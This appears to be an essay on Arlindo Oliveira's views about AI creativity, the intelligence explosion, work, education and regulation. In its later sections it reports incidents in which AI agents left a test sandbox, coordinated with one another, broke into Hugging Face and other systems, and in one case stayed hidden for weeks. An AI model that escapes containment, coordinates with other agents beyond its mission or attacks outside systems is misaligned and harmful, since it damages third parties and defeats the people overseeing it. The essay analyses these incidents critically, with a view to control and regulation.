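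In an article for *O Jornal Económico*, which DEI's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of (truly) new knowledge* summarises, Oliveira had expected truly new discoveries to come by a different route, from AI agents able to interact and keep learning. An AI agent, in current usage, is a language model with tools and some autonomy, so it can act as well as reply. The article traced three achievements to three ways of learning. Supervised learning uses examples that people have labelled, and led to face recognition. Reinforcement learning rewards a program for good results, and led to programs that play games. Self-supervised learning takes its answers from the data itself, as when a model predicts the next word, and led to fluent text. Oliveira argued that the knowledge such systems trained on still limited them. David Silver and Richard Sutton made a similar case in *Welcome to the Era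 of Experience* (2025).

The limit he described never applied well to games. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go from the rules alone by playing against itself, and it soon played better than any human on record. His argument may apply better to the experimental sciences, where a system has to act to find anything out.

### Art without a checker

Oliveira also wrote about machine creativity for the newspaper *Correio da Manhã*. According to DEI's summary, *Arlindo Oliveira reflects on machine creativity*, he starts from the fact that machines now create texts, images and music, something people once thought only humans could do. He welcomes this because it opens art to more people, but he sees difficulties over authenticity, copyright and the future of human creativity.

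Someone who can't draw can now illustrate a story for their children, which is a real gain. The illustrators whose pictures were used to train the model may have been paid nothing, and they now compete with it for commissions. Oliveira's word "democratises" describes what has changed for the person making the picture much better than what has changed for those illustrators.

Authenticity is harder to define. A proof by a machine is worth as much as the same proof by a person, because its value lies in being correct. No program can check a poem in that way, and readers often care who wrote it. *Os Lusíadas*, which recounts Vasco da Gama's voyage to India, is interesting partly because Camões had sailed to India himself. In 2019 Oliveira would not rule out that a machine could write such a poem. Even if one did, readers could not learn from it what the voyage was like for its author, because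 the author would not have made one.

### From "perhaps never" to an intelligence explosion

Oliveira's views on artificial general intelligence (AGI) changed a great deal in seven years. In 2019 he wrote that it might well never exist. In June 2026 he said on *Hora da Verdade*, a programme by Renascença and *Público*, "We are rapidly approaching the intelligence explosion". This is the English version of his words, which INESC used as a headline. INESC's notice also lists "the approaching threshold of recursive self-improvement" among the subjects of the interview.

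In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all intellectual activities could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. This loop is called recursive self-improvement.

Whether the loop explodes depends on how long each round takes. Suppose one generation of AI needs twelve months to produce its successor, and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The rounds then last 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on, and their total never exceeds 24 months, however many there are. If every round takes twelve months, progress is steady. Progress slows if improvements get harder to find faster than the systems get better at finding them. These figures are invented, and the real ones are disputed. Better programs speed up the thinking, but researchers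 also have to run experiments on large numbers of expensive chips, and those experiments may limit how fast each round can go.

"Rapidly approaching" has no date, so the remark is hard to judge. It isn't quite a forecast of AGI either, because the loop could start with a system that is very good at AI research but still poor at other work. Still, it is a much bolder statement about the near future than he used to make. In 2018 he quoted Amara's law to warn his audience against expecting too much from the next five years.

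## Jobs, universities and the control of AI agents, up to autumn 2026

Oliveira's forecasts about work are easier to check than his remark about an intelligence explosion, because he named particular tasks. In March 2024 he told Mais Educativa that automation would easily take over the most repetitive work. His examples were mostly writing tasks: replies to customers, summaries, reports on events, minutes of meetings, and due diligence (checking a company's records before buying or investing in it). He expected creative professions to remain, and defined them broadly to include people who work in varied surroundings and people who come up with products or business ideas.

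He thought the greatest danger was that employers would keep asking for specific skills and nobody would train people in them quickly enough.

### Routine tasks and junior staff

Automating a task doesn't necessarily remove the job. Suppose a call centre's workers spend half the day on routine questions and the other half on angry customers and unusual cases. If a program takes over the routine questions, the company can dismiss half its staff, or it can keep them all and answer the difficult calls faster. Oliveira forecast which tasks a machine could do, but that doesn't determine which option a company will choose.

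In November 2024 the podcast "Trinta e oito vírgula quatro" ("Thirty-Eight Point Four") asked Oliveira when the changes would come, and whether AI might help with productivity or a shortage of talent. Instituto Superior Técnico's *How will AI affect work?* lists these questions without his answers. The question about shortages matters for the forecast because a hotel that can't find a night receptionist can automate check-in without anyone losing a job, while a bank with enough staff and no new customers may use the same program to employ fewer people.

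Automation may worsen the shortage of training that Oliveira feared. Junior lawyers do much of the due diligence in a large law firm, and this work teaches them to recognise a bad contract. If a program reads the contracts instead, the firm saves money now but needs another way to train the senior lawyers it will want in fifteen years. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found signs of a wider problem in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). In the American occupations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by more than a tenth since late 2022, relative to that of young people in less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline.

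One of those occupations was software development, which fits poorly in Oliveira's category of repetitive work. Junior programmers create products, so by his 2024 description their jobs should have been fairly safe. He divided work by how repetitive it is, but experience seems to matter too. Judging by his later article on machine creativity, he also became less confident that creative work was safe.

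His mention of varied surroundings may prove the more useful part of the forecast. According to Instituto Superior Técnico's *Arlindo Oliveira took part in the opening of the conference series*, he told the opening of a series on AI in the physical world that this world is the greatest challenge for today's AI because it is unpredictable and keeps changing. By this reasoning, the job of an electrician who rewires old houses should last longer than many jobs that people consider more creative, because the electrician finds something different behind every wall.

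### What students can learn from AI

On the same podcast, Oliveira was asked how AI would change the education of new generations and what teachers would do in future. He returned to the subject in a lecture at the air force academy on 20 May 2026. Academia da Força Aérea's *Impacto das Tecnologias de Inteligência Artificial na Educação* (2026) announced the lecture as part of a series on the challenges of AI.

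That October, Martins (2026) reported in the newspaper *Diário As Beiras* that Oliveira had warned the day before that AI platforms were already passing on all the knowledge universities teach. The headline, *Tudo o que aprendem na universidade podem aprender com a IA* ("Everything you learn at university you can learn with AI"), quotes a stronger version of the claim.

The claim is close to true for knowledge that people can put into words, at least for undergraduate courses, but "everything" goes too far. A medical student can learn from a chatbot where the liver is and what makes it swell, but she needs to examine patients to learn what a swollen liver feels like under her hand.

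But having access to knowledge is different from learning it. A good public library has long held most of what an undergraduate needs to know, yet few people have taught themselves engineering there. A language model offers more than a library because it can, at any hour, explain a step again in simpler words, set an exercise and find the mistake in the student's attempt. Whether students learn more with it depends on how they use it.

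This leaves work for teachers even when a model can explain the subject as well as they can. A teacher leading the session can make students attempt a problem before they ask for help, whereas a student alone with a chatbot the night before a deadline may just ask for the answer.

Oliveira had noticed this danger himself. While the European Union was preparing to regulate AI, he warned on the radio programme *Fórum TSF* that people might become lazy, according to Instituto Superior Técnico's *An unexpected risk associated with the use of AI?*. This is probably the best objection to his October headline, because students can learn everything from AI if they do the work, but AI makes the work much easier to avoid.

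Patrícia Pereira da Silva, vice-rector of the University of Coimbra, raised another difficulty two weeks before his talk, warning that people may learn to use these tools without learning when to distrust them (Laranjeira, 2026, *Estamos a usar IA para pensar melhor ou para deixar de pensar?*). Beginners are the most exposed. If a model gives a beam half the strength it needs, an experienced engineer will notice because she knows roughly what the figure should be. A first-year student has no such estimate to check the answer against, and the wrong answer is worded as confidently as a correct one.

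Universities also examine people. A hospital hires a nurse partly because somebody independent has checked what she knows, and a chatbot can't yet replace that check, even if it taught her the same material. AI has made the check harder, since an essay written at home no longer shows much about its author. If Oliveira is right about knowledge, universities have reason to move time from lectures to laboratories and supervised exams.

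### Agents that left their test

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all," he wrote, adding that they thought it could happen by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that other people at leading AI companies then gave their own warnings.

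Three days later RTP, the Portuguese public broadcaster, asked Oliveira about it. In *Investigador português admite riscos conceptuais da IA e apela à regulamentação* (2026), he called Coxon's opinion one in "a vast spectrum", running from the most conservative to the view that the danger has a reasonable probability. This is true, but it leaves out his own position on the spectrum.

In June, Oliveira said that the intelligence explosion was rapidly approaching. Coxon was warning about a similar prospect, self-improving superintelligence, according to The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026). Anyone who expects AI to start improving itself soon but is less worried than Coxon about the result needs a reason to think that people will keep control while it happens.

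Coxon's post is better evidence that people inside the companies are afraid than that their fears are justified. They know the systems well, but many of them may have chosen the job because they already believed AI would become extremely powerful. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon had not explained what anyone should do, an omission that makes his warning less useful but no less likely to be true.

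Oliveira then explained how a computer program could put anyone at risk. An agent that organises a trip does the whole job by interacting with the internet. In the recent cases, he said, some agents "decided to talk to one another, then decided to invade other machines".

RTP does not name the cases, but his description closely fits an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. During tests, OpenAI's models left their isolated environment, connected to the internet and entered the internal system of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Estado de Minas' *Quase 700 agentes de IA da OpenAI colaboraram em ataque autônomo* (2026), outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, counted 688 agents and found that they had swapped ideas on a shared message board. One agent had issued hundreds of instructions to the others,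 although nobody had programmed it to coordinate them. Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had reported similar episodes.

Oliveira's use of "decided" is surprising, because he had said in 2024 that language models completely lacked plans and goals. He may have chosen the word because it was easy for a television audience to follow. But agents that divide up work and follow a coordinator do have plans in a minimal sense, whether or not they experience anything, and it would be hard to describe what happened without a word like "decided".

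### Was it out of control?

Oliveira did not think the agents had acted completely outside human control, because people had put them in an environment to test their capabilities.

He was partly right. People started the test and chose the models. OpenAI let the investigators into its offices, and its records were enough for them to work out afterwards what the agents had written to each other.

But the isolated environment was itself the means of control. Engineers build one so that an agent can attempt dangerous things without reaching anybody else's computers, and these agents reached them. People meant to control the agents during the test, and the break-in shows that they failed. Hugging Face was also not part of the test.

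He could reply that the agents were only doing what the test encouraged, but in the wrong place. If engineers ask a program to show how well it can attack computers, an attack on the wrong computer looks more like a poorly contained test than a rebellion. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who imagines that the agents wanted their freedom, but it doesn't fully fit the investigators' findings. The agents' tendency to cooperate led them to carry out tasks outside the missions OpenAI had given them. An attack also does the computer's owner the same damage whatever the agents' motive.

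Other cases make it harder to treat the July incident as an isolated accident. Three days before the interview, Euronews' *Alemanha* (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki and that the case had stayed hidden for weeks. InfoMoney's *Agentes do caos?* (2026) reported that, by 26 September, OpenAI's technology had been involved in more than 15 incidents of varying severity in the two months since the company first announced that its agents had broken containment. Oliveira could not have known that total when he spoke, but it weakens his reassurance, because a company that keeps having such incidents doesn't reliably control its agents, even if it can eventually shut each one down.

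Some evidence also supports his view. Euronews' *Estados Unidos e Canadá* (2026) describes agents that tried to attack American and Canadian government sites and failed. An agent that escapes its test still has to get past other people's security, and it will often fail to do so.

RTP's summary of the interview says Oliveira admitted that there is no "zero risk" in the safety and control of AI. This is a clear retreat from his 2024 statement that control was total, though a small one, since even aspirin and air travel carry some risk. He did not give even a rough estimate of the size of the risk, which people need to decide how much to worry. The summary adds that "they will be protected", but does not make clear who or what "they" refers to.

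### Regulating uses and regulating tests

He proposed regulating the use of these systems to address the danger. He had said earlier on *Fórum TSF* that high-risk uses, such as medical or legal work, needed rules, and had predicted that separate rules for particular sectors would follow.

Rules of this kind suit a program that reads X-rays, because a health regulator can require evidence that it works before a hospital buys it. They would have done little about the agents that entered Hugging Face, because no doctor or lawyer was using those agents and the harm came from the developer's own testing. To prevent a repeat, a law would have to cover what companies do before they release a model, for instance by setting standards for isolated environments and requiring prompt reports when an agent escapes. The German case shows why reporting matters, since a regulator can't respond to an incident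 that stays hidden for weeks.

The EU's AI Act partly does this. Since August 2025 it has required the makers of the most powerful general models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. But it broadly exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, so how far it applies inside a company's laboratory is debatable.

Oliveira told the Lisbon law firm VdA that regulating AI would be "a bit like regulating the world", because it would be in phones, cars and computers. This is a good argument for his sector-by-sector approach, since no single authority understands both cars and medicine. It applies much less to the agents in these incidents, because only a few companies build the most capable models and a regulator can inspect them.

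In the same remarks he discussed whether AI might one day predict votes so precisely that elections would become unnecessary. He called this a thought experiment and said we are "still very far from this". Replacing elections with even a perfect prediction would defeat much of their purpose, because it would transfer the power to remove a government from citizens to whoever runs the program.

Oliveira has also continued to work on policy. According to INESC-ID, he was chosen in January 2025 to chair the committee that monitors Portugal's National Artificial Intelligence Agenda, part of the digital strategy the government had approved the month before. The committee's task was to help shape strategies for a "robust and innovative AI ecosystem", which mainly means developing and adopting the technology.

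Two of the other three members represented Accelerat.ai and the Center for Responsible AI, consortia within Portugal's EU-funded recovery plan, and Oliveira's laboratory, INESC-ID, belongs to both. A small country has few AI experts without such ties, and people who run AI projects know what those projects need. But they also benefit if the agenda is generous to them, so the committee would be better with members who have nothing to gain from the agenda.

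The agenda can affect whether Portuguese companies use AI well and whether workers get the training he called for in 2024. It can do little about a test that OpenAI runs in California. To control such tests, Portugal depends on American law and on whatever the European Union can require of companies that want to sell there.
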